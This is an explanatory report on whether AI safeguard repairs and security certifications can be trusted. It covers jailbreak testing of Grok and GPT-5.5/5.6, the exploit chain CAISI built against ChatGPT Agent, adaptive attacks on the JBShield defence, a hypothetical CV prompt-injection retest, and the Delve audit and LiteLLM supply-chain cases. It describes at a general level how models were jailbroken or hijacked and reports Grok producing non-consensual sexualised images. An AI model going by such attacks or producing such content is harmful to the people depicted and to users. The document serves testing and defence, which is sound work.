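After X announced limits on Grok's public output, nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that it did so for 45 of 55 prompts (about 82 per cent) in the first round and 29 of 43 (about 67 per cent) in a follow-up.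 If the two rounds used comparable prompts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the figures are not good evidence that Grok improved. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, which suggests that Grok's developer could have done much better with existing methods.

After the repair, Grok's public X account no longer produced sexualised images in such large numbers, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, another edition of the Reuters story. But users could still get such images from the chatbot in private. X had restricted one outlet without giving the underlying model an adequate safeguard. Someone who retested only the public account, where the scandal had been visible, might well have concluded that the problem was largely solved.

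SpaceXAI later told GAO that it had improved Grok. But GAO had tested only whether the chatbot would help plan attacks, so this assurance doesn't establish how Grok now responds when someone asks it to undress a person in a photograph.

### A repair that the tester could not verify

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before its release in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak got the model to give prohibited help on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

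OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version OpenAI gave it was misconfigured. OpenAI disclosed this, which many companies might not have done, and did not claim that AISI had approved the fix.

The same document also contains a more reassuring result. Other outside testers had run separate campaigns against the cyber safeguards, and the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and verified. Those attacks were different from AISI's, so the result does not independently confirm that AISI's jailbreak was fixed. It shows only that the final version stopped attacks OpenAI already knew about.

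AISI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to its findings. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round so far, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

This doesn't prove that the GPT-5.5 repair failed, because GPT-5.6 was a new model with additional safeguards. AISI also had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of its monitoring system and immediate feedback on what the filters had flagged. That help may explain why AISI succeeded within hours while FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, AISI expected similar jailbreaks, which suggests it didn't think OpenAI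 had removed the underlying weakness.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then measured how many tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark an attacker could complete with the best one. The attacker completed 83.0 per cent with blocking switched off, 10.0 per cent with the initial safeguards on, and 0 per cent after further repairs. OpenAI noted that the last figure applied "for this attack". Such a long search might mean that comparable attacks take a lot of computing to find by automated methods, but AISI's experts had found others much more quickly.

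In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It based the claim on offline tests and on internal and external attacks followed by repairs. The comparison may well be right, but it doesn't show how easily an expert could jailbreak GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI later reported regressions in jailbreak resistance, which suggests that a repair made for one model may not carry over to the next.

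### Repairs that reached further

Some repairs do more than stop the reported attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of testing by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They attacked Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for detecting jailbreaks, and found weaknesses before and after release.

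Anthropic says that it patched some prompt injection weaknesses. It went further after a universal jailbreak evaded its usual detection methods, restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. This is the clearest example of a developer treating one successful attack as a sign of a broader flaw. But Anthropic published no success rates for new attacks of that class before and after the redesign, so outsiders can't tell how much difference it made. When Anthropic published its account, it was also still improving its defences using another effective universal jailbreak, which government testers had recently produced with an automated system.

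OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but it then combined them with an attack on the AI itself and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

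The speed is impressive, especially since the first ShadowLeak fix took 11 weeks. Conventional software flaws may be easier to repair permanently, because a programmer can often find and correct the faulty code. It is harder to stop attackers from misleading the AI. If OpenAI closed the software vulnerabilities, an attacker might still fool the agent but would no longer gain the same control.

AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025 and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some filters. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the full system substantially stronger as a result. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker's account before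 the work was finished.

That result is more useful than a report that OpenAI had blocked the original jailbreaks, because it shows what happened when the testers looked for new ones. It is also an example of how account monitoring can make up for a model's remaining weaknesses. But during AISI's tests, OpenAI switched off the system that bans accounts, so the claim about bans is a prediction based on the number of warnings.

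Government testers have also seen progress across the industry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the stronger one for certain malicious requests. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Repairs can therefore greatly benefit the public even if no developer can honestly say its model is fixed.

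An academic study provides the retest figures that the companies' accounts lack. JBShield, a published defence, examines a language model's internal activity while the model reads a prompt, and flags the prompt only if it detects signs of both a harmful request and a jailbreak. Its inventors reported an attack success rate of 0 per cent in some settings on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. Their tests included attacks adjusted to evade JBShield.

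Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, designed a better adaptive attack. Its success rate averaged 46.2 per cent across five configurations of the detector and was 53.4 per cent in the worst one. When they attacked the complete defence, which is also meant to steer the model away from harmful answers, the rate reached 30.7 per cent. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not remove the weakness, so Derya and Sunar concluded that the flaw was in its design.

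Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that checks for signs of refusal at several points in the model's processing, rather than relying on JBShield's two signals. Against the attack that had defeated JBShield, the new detector scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it perfectly separates attacks from other prompts. A developer might have announced a repair at that point, but Derya and Sunar went on to design an attack specifically for the new defence, with full knowledge of how it worked. The best version of this attack succeeded 7 per cent of the time and needed 13 times as much computing.

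If that multiple is relative to the attack on JBShield, the computation needed for each successful jailbreak rose about 86-fold (13 × 46.2 ÷ 7). This is strong evidence of improvement, because each defence was tested against an attack designed for it. It is not conclusive, because Derya and Sunar tested their own defence, as JBShield's inventors had, and another team might find a better attack. They also concentrated on one family of jailbreaks, so the result is weak evidence about other families.

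### A worked retest

Suppose the vendor tells the manager that it has fixed the CV attack. She hires a tester, who sends the original hidden line to the old and new versions of the chatbot 100 times each. The tester also writes 100 variants that the vendor has not seen and sends each variant once to each version. An attempt succeeds if the chatbot gives the CV top marks. All the numbers are invented.

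| Attack | Success before the fix | Success after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The original hidden line | 80% | 0% |
| Variants the vendor has not seen | 80% | 70% |
| At least one success in three independent tries with variants | 99.2% | 97.3% |

The vendor can claim that the original attack no longer works on the current version. The attack failed in all 100 trials, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 3 per cent, provided the trials are independent. But most new variants of the hidden instructions in CVs still work, so the vendor can't claim to have fixed the underlying flaw. A candidate who can try three variants has almost as good a chance of success as before the patch.

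If the tester had used a different set of 100 variants for each version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ten-point fall would run from about −2 to 22 points, so there might have been no real improvement. Using the same variants for both versions makes the comparison more precise. If ten of them stopped working and none started, a result that lopsided would arise by chance only about one time in 500. The vendor could then reasonably claim a small improvement against attacks like these.

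A vendor that combined the two sets of results could make the repair look much better. If half of the test messages were copies of the original and half were variants, the overall success rate would fall from 80 to 35 per cent. With nine copies for every variant, it would fall to 7 per cent. Both figures would be accurate for the same chatbot, since only the mix of test messages would differ.

The mix of real attackers matters in the same way. If a jailbreak has spread on social media, and nine out of ten candidates copy it and give up when it fails, the fix cuts the success rate to 7 per cent and may be well worth making quickly. If all the candidates switch to a variant, the rate is 70 per cent. The manager probably doesn't know which kind of candidate she will get, so she needs the two results separately.

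The figures suggest that the vendor blocked the reported line but did little to stop similar attacks. A good filter for hidden instructions should have lowered the variants' success rate much further. But if the vendor had removed the chatbot's ability to book interviews, the variants could still earn top marks 70 or 80 per cent of the time without getting anyone an interview. The tester should therefore record both the marks and the bookings. If the unseen variants still lead to bookings, the manager can ask the vendor to remove the chatbot's booking access while it works on a better filter.

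## What security certificates and paid auditors have missed

The agency's manager could order that retest because somebody had already found the CV attack. She depends on inspections that the vendor arranged and paid for to check the rest of its security, such as who holds its passwords and how it releases new software versions. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a company that helps others through such inspections, of faking them. Within a week, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, widely used AI software whose maker had been a Delve customer.

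The certificates may have been sound even though the malware got through, because sound certificates might not have kept the attackers out.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of its customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports had been public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, wrote to customers that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. He denied that anything was wrong with the audits.

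The detailed accusations came in DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), a long post online by 19 March. The pseudonymous writer claims to work for a Delve customer and to have investigated with people at other customers. The post alleges that Delve supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. Audit firms then allegedly signed the reports without checking them. DeepDelver also says that the public security page Delve produced for the writer's company listed a penetration test (in which hired hackers look for weaknesses) that nobody had carried out.

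In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, which TechInformed dates to 20 March, Delve denied faking anything. It said it does not issue reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that its ready-made minutes and policies are templates for customers to correct.

Both sides agree that Delve gave customers ready-written documents and provided draft reports. The dispute is largely about whether the auditors did any checking of their own. If a customer accepted minutes of a meeting that had never happened, an auditor who asked a director about the meeting would probably have found out.

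### What the leaked reports show

DeepDelver's best evidence comes from comparing the leaked files, which include 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO/IEC 27001 documents. The post concentrates on SOC 2, so its case about the ISO certificates is less developed. One sentence about security software appears in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. Delve says its customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on the same standards, so their reports naturally overlap. That reasonably explains similar descriptions of controls.

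It is less convincing for the test results. The leak included 259 Type 2 reports, which have to state what the auditor found when testing each control. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the audit period. If 99 per cent of such companies keep every customer for that long, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7 per cent. If 90 per cent do, the chance would be less than one in 500 billion.

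All 259 reports were also missing the same word in a sentence about security incidents. They all had a remark about incidents where the result for a control on cybersecurity insurance should have been. Somebody evidently copied these results from a template.

But the files were drafts, and a draft might contain placeholder results that the auditor later replaces, which would be sloppy but not fraudulent. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms signed the same text, which anyone with access to the drafts and the signed reports could check by comparing them. DeepDelver also says that two firms handled nearly all of Delve's recent customers. One of them, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy blog Development Corporate.

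Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should arouse curiosity. A buyer would have had little chance of noticing such a pattern, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a buyer normally sees one vendor's report at a time. In a single report, a quarter without incidents or departing customers looks ordinary.

DeepDelver also says Delve told the writer's company that it had never failed an audit. If the auditors passed sound and unsound companies alike, a pass should not change the manager's estimate of the vendor. But a perfect record could also have an innocent explanation, since a firm that prepares customers for audits can delay each audit until the customer is ready.

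### What Delve said afterwards

On 24 March, Delve offered its customers free re-audits and penetration tests. Kaushik later wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had stopped any automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik admitted that something was wrong with the process but did not concede that any report was false.

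He also said that the accusations came from a cyberattack, in which someone bought Delve's service under false pretences and took internal data. If so, readers have reason to wonder about the attacker's motive and what the attacker may have left out, but the attack would not explain why 259 companies had identical test results. The re-audits would be better evidence than either side's statements, particularly if Delve published how often the new auditors disagreed with the old ones.

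In early April, the start-up programme Y Combinator asked Delve to leave, according to *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services. The post also describes a quarrel over Delve's use of another start-up's software, so the expulsion is weak evidence about the audits. AICPA has not named the compliance vendor it is looking into, and the central allegations against Delve remain unproven.

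### Malware in LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. It is a valuable target because companies that use it often store their keys for several AI services there. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public library that programmers install Python software from. The malware collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers.

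PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports the security firm CloudSEK's estimate of how many organisations the attack exposed. CloudSEK reconstructed the figure from the available traces and said it needed independent verification.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026) gave LiteLLM's own explanation in *Security Townhall Updates*, three days after the attack. The company's release pipeline, which automatically tests and publishes its software, included a security scanner called Trivy. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the pipeline automatically installed the bad version. The attackers then found the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, because every stage of the pipeline shared one environment where they were permanently stored.

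The attackers thus got in through the security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its software before release. An auditor who saw that scanner in use might well have counted it in the company's favour.

LiteLLM described itself on its enterprise page as certified for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, and Digital Today reports that the company had hired Delve twice to obtain security certifications. The allegations about Delve's methods do not show that LiteLLM's reports contained false evidence, so it is still unclear whether its certificates were sound.

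SOC 2 includes a criterion on managing suppliers, as TechInformed points out, and auditors commonly look at who has access to credentials. In a sound audit, a demanding auditor could have pressed LiteLLM on the shared environment and the permanent credentials, and the attackers might then have found less to steal. But no audit completed before 19 March could have found the compromise of the Trivy scanner, which its maker, Aqua Security, dates to that day, five days before the malicious releases.

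### A new audit and a second attack

On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek both certifications again. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia said the company would work with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, posted on 8 September, states that an independent auditor had validated the work and that the recertification was complete. It does not name the auditor, give the period covered or mention ISO/IEC 27001.

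Six weeks later, on 21 October, attackers published another malicious version. It was available on PyPI for less than two hours, and The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites a count of about 49,000 downloads.

LiteLLM first suspected a software flaw, but Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, later traced the attack to a master key that had been in a public repository since May. LiteLLM had noticed the mistake at the time and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. In October, the attackers used it to obtain an access token with the organisation owner's powers.

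A rule introduced after March might still have stopped them. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish new versions. But earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the rule so two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes.

The new SOC 2 report probably covered some of the time when the key was exposed. If the audit period began after the 30 March announcement and lasted at least three months, it must have included part of June, when the key was public and still worked. An auditor could have missed the key without being at fault, because it belonged to an experimental platform that may have been outside the report's scope, and auditors usually test a sample of records. The table shows what a careful SOC 2 Type 2 audit might have done about the weaknesses behind both attacks.

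| Weakness | Attack | What a careful audit might have done |
|---|---|---|
| All stages of the release pipeline shared one environment | March | Reported it, if LiteLLM had committed itself to keeping them apart |
| Publishing credentials were permanently available in that environment | March | Questioned it as part of a check on access |
| The pipeline installed new versions of Trivy automatically | March | Asked how LiteLLM vetted suppliers' updates, without knowing that Trivy would be compromised |
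| Nobody cancelled an exposed master key | October | Found it, if the platform was in scope and the auditor picked that record |
| A token on the platform had the owner's full powers | October | Found it in a review of access rights, again if the platform was in scope |
| LiteLLM relaxed its publishing rule that week | October | Nothing, because the report was already out |

So a sound audit could have made either attack harder but could not have ruled it out. The October attack is more informative because by then LiteLLM had replaced Delve, rebuilt its pipeline and obtained a new report. We can't infer from one company how much good audits reduce the risk in general, and we don't know how many attacks the new controls stopped.

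### A valid signature on malware

LiteLLM had also started signing its releases after March. A digital signature lets users check where software came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Dholakia and Jaff had written that signing would keep releases safe even if someone stole the publishing credentials.

In October, the attackers controlled the signing pipeline. LiteLLM (2026) later acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Users who checked only that LiteLLM had signed the software would have had no reason to reject it, because the signature correctly identified the software's source but was not evidence that it was safe.

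Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* (2026) reports that the build records for one version of the software listed a source project whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen, a clue that more careful users might have spotted.

### Flaws that other examiners found

SOC 2 auditors do not normally search a product's code for mistakes, and in LiteLLM's case other people found several. Dholakia and Jaff wrote on 27 March that, as far as their investigation showed, nobody without valid credentials could attack LiteLLM's proxy, the server that passes requests to AI models. A week later, LiteLLM disclosed a critical flaw that let attackers bypass authentication in deployments with an optional feature switched on.

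At the end of April, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw that allowed SQL injection, the older kind of attack that David C compared with prompt injection. The flaw was in the code that checks users' keys, and it affected versions from before the March attack until well after it. An outside security firm, Veria Labs, was already auditing the proxy, but LiteLLM learned of the flaw from someone who reported it for a reward. Even specialists who examine the code itself can miss a well-understood kind of mistake.

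None of this contradicts a SOC 2 report. But a buyer who wants to judge the software itself would learn more from a code review or a record of bug bounty reports. A long list of fixed flaws can still mean either that the software is weak or that people are looking hard for flaws.

### How stolen keys weaken AI safeguards

Both attacks exploited weaknesses in ordinary computer security, without jailbreaking a model. They still matter for AI safeguards because many safeguards depend on knowing who the user is. A developer that monitors accounts, bans suspicious ones or applies looser rules to trusted customers assumes that the person using an account is its owner, so a thief with a stolen key benefits from the owner's good record.

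Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, according to The Vanguard USA. Its report links this to criminals' practice of running AI services on other people's accounts. They may only want to avoid paying, but the same access would be useful to someone whose own account a developer had banned.

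The recruitment agency's manager should therefore treat the vendor's SOC 2 report as relevant to the chatbot's safeguards, even though the report doesn't test them. Mondaq's commentary suggests questions she could ask about the report, such as whether it covers the systems the chatbot depends on, including any gateway such as LiteLLM, and what the vendor has changed since the audit period ended. She could also ask when that period ended, who did the audit, and whether that firm had any conflict of interest. In October, the answer about changes would have been the most revealing, provided LiteLLM had told its customers that it was relaxing the publishing rule.

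### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Delve's customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. An audit firm that depended on the network for work would have had a strong reason to keep Delve happy, because a strict auditor who gets work through a platform could lose hundreds of clients, rather than the one client that an auditor hired directly risks losing.

Customers may also care more about getting a report than about what is in it. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked the writer's company for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 and also included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, that would be only $30 an hour. DeepDelver admits that the company accepted the offer quickly because it wanted to get the job done, and that it knowingly adopted inaccurate policies. If this account is right, the company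 had little interest in a strict audit.

The same conflict of interest divides people who want licensed auditors for AI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, has argued for independent verification organisations. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed something similar. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion piece by a policy analyst who opposes the idea, describes how it would work:

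1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes.
2. It licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them.
3. Developers who choose to take part must get a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return they receive some protection from legal liability.

An organisation that fails to uphold the standards can lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulators could also impose meaningful penalties on developers. Scholl says Fathom's version lacks this power.

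According to Scholl, Freedman argues that independent verifiers would separate technical facts from political choices about what to do with them. Competition is also supposed to encourage verifiers to find better ways of measuring safety. The proposal would also address a weakness of SOC 2, which lets a company partly set the standard for its own audit. If the government required a chatbot to resist a certain level of attack, a vendor could not avoid the test by leaving jailbreaks out of its commitments.

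Scholl replies that developers would shop around for a lenient verifier, as banks did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid credit-rating agencies to judge how safe the bundles were. If an analyst at one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could take its business to a competitor. So the agencies, though they too had government approval, gave top ratings to bundles that did not deserve them.

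Scholl argues that the agencies responded sensibly to their incentives. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. He gives the more recent example of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose accountants were fined just $745,000. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Regulators might be just as reluctant to withdraw the licence of one of the few organisations able to examine advanced AI.

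Scholl also doesn't expect customers to insist on strict checks. The buyer of a building doesn't want it to burn down, so she has a reason to care about the fire inspection. But some AI buyers might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because they would get more useful features and other people would bear much of the risk.

The comparison with rating agencies is strongest for rare disasters. If a verifier wrongly certifies that a model won't help cause a catastrophe, nobody may discover the mistake for years, and by then a fine would be useless. Liability protection could make this worse, since it removes one of the developer's reasons to want an accurate answer.

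It is weaker for jailbreaks because a government can check much sooner whether a certificate was deserved. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours to get usable attack information from each of four chatbots. A regulator could run similar covert tests on a sample of certified products and withdraw the licences of verifiers whose certified products repeatedly failed. Verifiers would then be penalised within months instead of after a decade. This would work only if the regulator had its own skilled testers, and governments have too few, which is part of the appeal of private verifiers.

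Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their verifiers. Scholl notes that random assignment was discussed as part of the solution for rating agencies, but he argues that it would destroy the competition meant to improve AI testing. That objection applies only if verifiers have to compete for developers' approval. A regulator could assign most of the work at random and give a larger share to verifiers whose findings best matched its own retests, so that they competed on accuracy. Developers could pay into a common fund so that they couldn't directly reward a lenient verifier.

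Such a scheme would deal with an auditor's reasons for ignoring problems, but even a strict auditor can miss a problem by checking the wrong place or checking at the wrong time. After March, LiteLLM replaced the company that had arranged its certifications, yet a master key LiteLLM had marked for cancellation in May still worked when the attackers used it in October. A better-designed market for AI verifiers would still need rules on how soon a product must be re-examined after it changes.

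## How badges and scores affect the trust of users and buyers

An outdated certificate, or one that never covered attacks on the chatbot, gives the recruitment agency's manager false assurance only if she relies on it as evidence that the chatbot resists attack. Researchers can study whether people rely on badges and scores this way by testing whether they notice them, trust the product more, understand what the badge or score covers, and make different decisions. Most experiments on AI labels have focused on trust, and their results conflict.

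### Whether labels raise trust in AI

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), an early study, began with interviews of 12 people who did not work with AI. The researchers then surveyed 302 people in Switzerland whose ages and genders matched those of the population. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as screening job applications, and rated both from 0 to 100. Next, the researchers described the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label for digital services, and asked people to rate both uses again as if the AI had earned it.

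| Use of AI | What people rated | Average without label | Average with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Trust | 49 | 58 |
| High stakes | Willingness to use | 53 | 61 |
| Low stakes | Trust | 67 | 73 |
| Low stakes | Willingness to use | 72 | 76 |

All four increases were statistically significant. But participants rated the same AI twice and heard about the label in between, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers expected. The study also had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without hearing about the label. The foundation that issues the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, though Scharowski and colleagues state that independent researchers did all the work.

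*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three later experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people, that avoided the first problem by showing a label to only some participants. The AI systems and the label were fictional. The label raised trust and intention to use the AI in all three experiments, but by very different amounts. On a seven-point scale, it raised intention to use a hiring system by 1.1 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second, even though the system and the label were the same. In the third, the increase was about 0.6 points. That is probably the best estimate, because the third sample was the largest and resembled the UK population, while the first two consisted mainly of young people in Germany recruited through social media and direct messages.

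In the third experiment, labelling one system also lowered people's ratings of another that had no label. Participants who could compare the unlabelled system with a labelled one rated its competence and reliability at 3.9 out of 7, while those who saw no labels rated it at 4.2. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the researchers told participants that the system had not received a label, and vendors seldom advertise this. Still, it gives vendors a commercial reason to get a badge, whatever the badge covers.

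Two other studies found little or no effect on trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally left trust in an AI system unchanged, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski et al., 2025), 520 people imagined investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser, and others that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences. Neither statement changed trust much compared with no information.

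Who issued the label may explain part of the disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label using criteria from a European Commission expert group, which sounds authoritative. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award such a label, 86 per cent of people named the government or a non-governmental organisation and only 5 per cent named a company. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) were divided over whether companies should certify themselves.

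A label's effect may also depend on people's initial trust. Tausch and colleagues describe a theory that labels help products that people distrust and add little once trust passes a certain point. The Swiss results fit this theory, since trust rose more for the high-stakes uses, where it had started lower. But de Almeida and colleagues found that the label worked about equally well at high and low stakes.

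### Whether people know what a label covers

The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Eleven of the 12 Swiss interviewees said the security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction". Participants also noticed that the label did not include a measure of the AI's accuracy, and some warned that without one the label could lead to "blind trust".

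In the survey, willingness to use the hiring system rose from 36 to 64 with the label, the most striking change that Scharowski and colleagues mention. The label requires equal treatment of users, which is a good reason for job applicants to feel more comfortable, but it does not establish that the system can tell a good applicant from a bad one. The survey did not ask people which of these they thought the label covered, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from a misunderstanding.

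People may also want assurances that they find hard to understand. In the 2024 study of seals, participants had the most trouble understanding seals for formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property), yet they wanted these seals most. In the investment study, certification or proof mainly affected how well people felt they understood the adviser, which is different from how well they actually understood it.

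More detail on a label doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In their second experiment, de Almeida and colleagues compared a plain label with one that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The longer label raised people's belief in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points. It didn't show how well the system had met each requirement, though the increase could be a reasonable response to learning what the certifier had checked.

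### Whether trust changes decisions

People can say they would use a product without giving anything up, so researchers learn more from choices that involve money. Surveys on labels for connected devices, such as home cameras, have asked about such choices. *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) summarises one in which 180 people were willing to pay a substantial premium for devices with better security and privacy. *Security Update Labels* (2019) describes an earlier survey in which security mattered to people buying a camera or a smart thermostat but not a smart toothbrush, and reports a similar difference between products in its own study. These results suggest that security labels can affect what people buy. But a buyer might pay extra for a camera because she understands its label, or because she wrongly thinks the label means nobody can hack the camera.

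In the investment study, participants decided how much of an imaginary €10,000 to entrust to an adviser. The median amount was 30 per cent higher for the adviser with a mathematical proof, but Tausch and colleagues treat this only as a descriptive difference, and the sums in their abstract exceed the €10,000 participants had. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed participants' trust far more than any certificate did.

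That is encouraging for products whose faults soon become visible. But a weak safeguard looks the same as a strong one until somebody attacks it, so the manager could use a vulnerable chatbot for a year and grow more confident every month.

A warning may also change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people on an AI system that tended to flatter and agree with its users. Some participants saw a label disclosing this tendency, and others saw one describing its possible effects. Both labels lowered trust in the system's morals and performance, but by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter. The labels had limited effect on how much the system's advice swayed people. Taking advice in a conversation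 differs from buying a product, and a buyer with time to think might take a warning more seriously. Still, the result is a reason to measure what people do after reading about a weakness, as well as what they say about the product.

### Whether corporate buyers read the report

The agency's manager could request the vendor's full SOC 2 report instead of accepting the badge, but several practitioners claim that buyers often don't. One, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement*, says many organisations ask whether a vendor has SOC 2 without requesting the report or understanding how a Type 1 audit differs from a Type 2. NCC Group's *When assessing a third party is a SOC 2 report enough* says organisations rarely take the time to read and understand the report fully.

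Compass IT Compliance's *What Are Buyers Actually Looking for in Your SOC 2 Type 2 Report?* describes buyers who check four or five controls and watch how quickly the vendor answers a follow-up question. The reader is often a junior analyst or software. Checking a few controls can be sensible if the buyer picks the ones she cares about. If the manager searched the report for hostile messages and found nothing, she would learn within minutes that it doesn't cover them, which is the most important fact about its scope.

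None of these accounts includes figures, and the two consultancies sell services to companies that deal with SOC 2. There seems to be no published survey of whether procurement staff read the report or accept the badge. The nearest is *The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026*, a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries sponsored by Sophos, which sells security products. Only 5 per cent said they and their organisation fully trusted their cybersecurity vendors.

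Buyers this sceptical may still accept a badge because their company's rules require one. In the same survey, 78 per cent said that their IT team and senior leaders disagreed about which vendors were trustworthy. So even if someone in the company has read the report and seen its limits, someone else may choose the vendor.

### Why higher trust is not enough

Suppose a manager's trust in a chatbot rises from 49 to 58 when she sees a certificate. She may have been too suspicious before, and if so, the certificate brought her trust closer to the right level. Scharowski and colleagues could not tell which rating was right because their survey only described AI systems, so they had no actual performance to compare the ratings with.

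A badge can also give false assurance without changing average trust, for example when one buyer in ten cancels a test because of it.

Some researchers have compared people's trust with how well a system works. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK judge 15 skin lesions with the help of an AI system, and varied what they told participants beforehand about the system's limitations. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) simulated a market, varied the share of poor AI systems and the amount of disclosure, and compared people's choices with those of an ideal buyer who applies Bayes' rule.

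The closest study to a direct test is *Certified But Imperfect* (Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues, 2026), a human-computer interaction conference paper that examined both certification and system performance. According to a second-hand summary by OwnYourAI, unreliable performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, so their trust fell more sharply. A badge on a bad product can therefore hurt the vendor, but only once customers can see that the product is bad. With a weak safeguard, customers have to decide whether to rely on it before then.

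### An experiment that would test for false assurance

A direct test would put the same badge on sound and defective products, with and without a stated weakness, and record what buyers do. No published experiment appears to have done this for AI safeguards.

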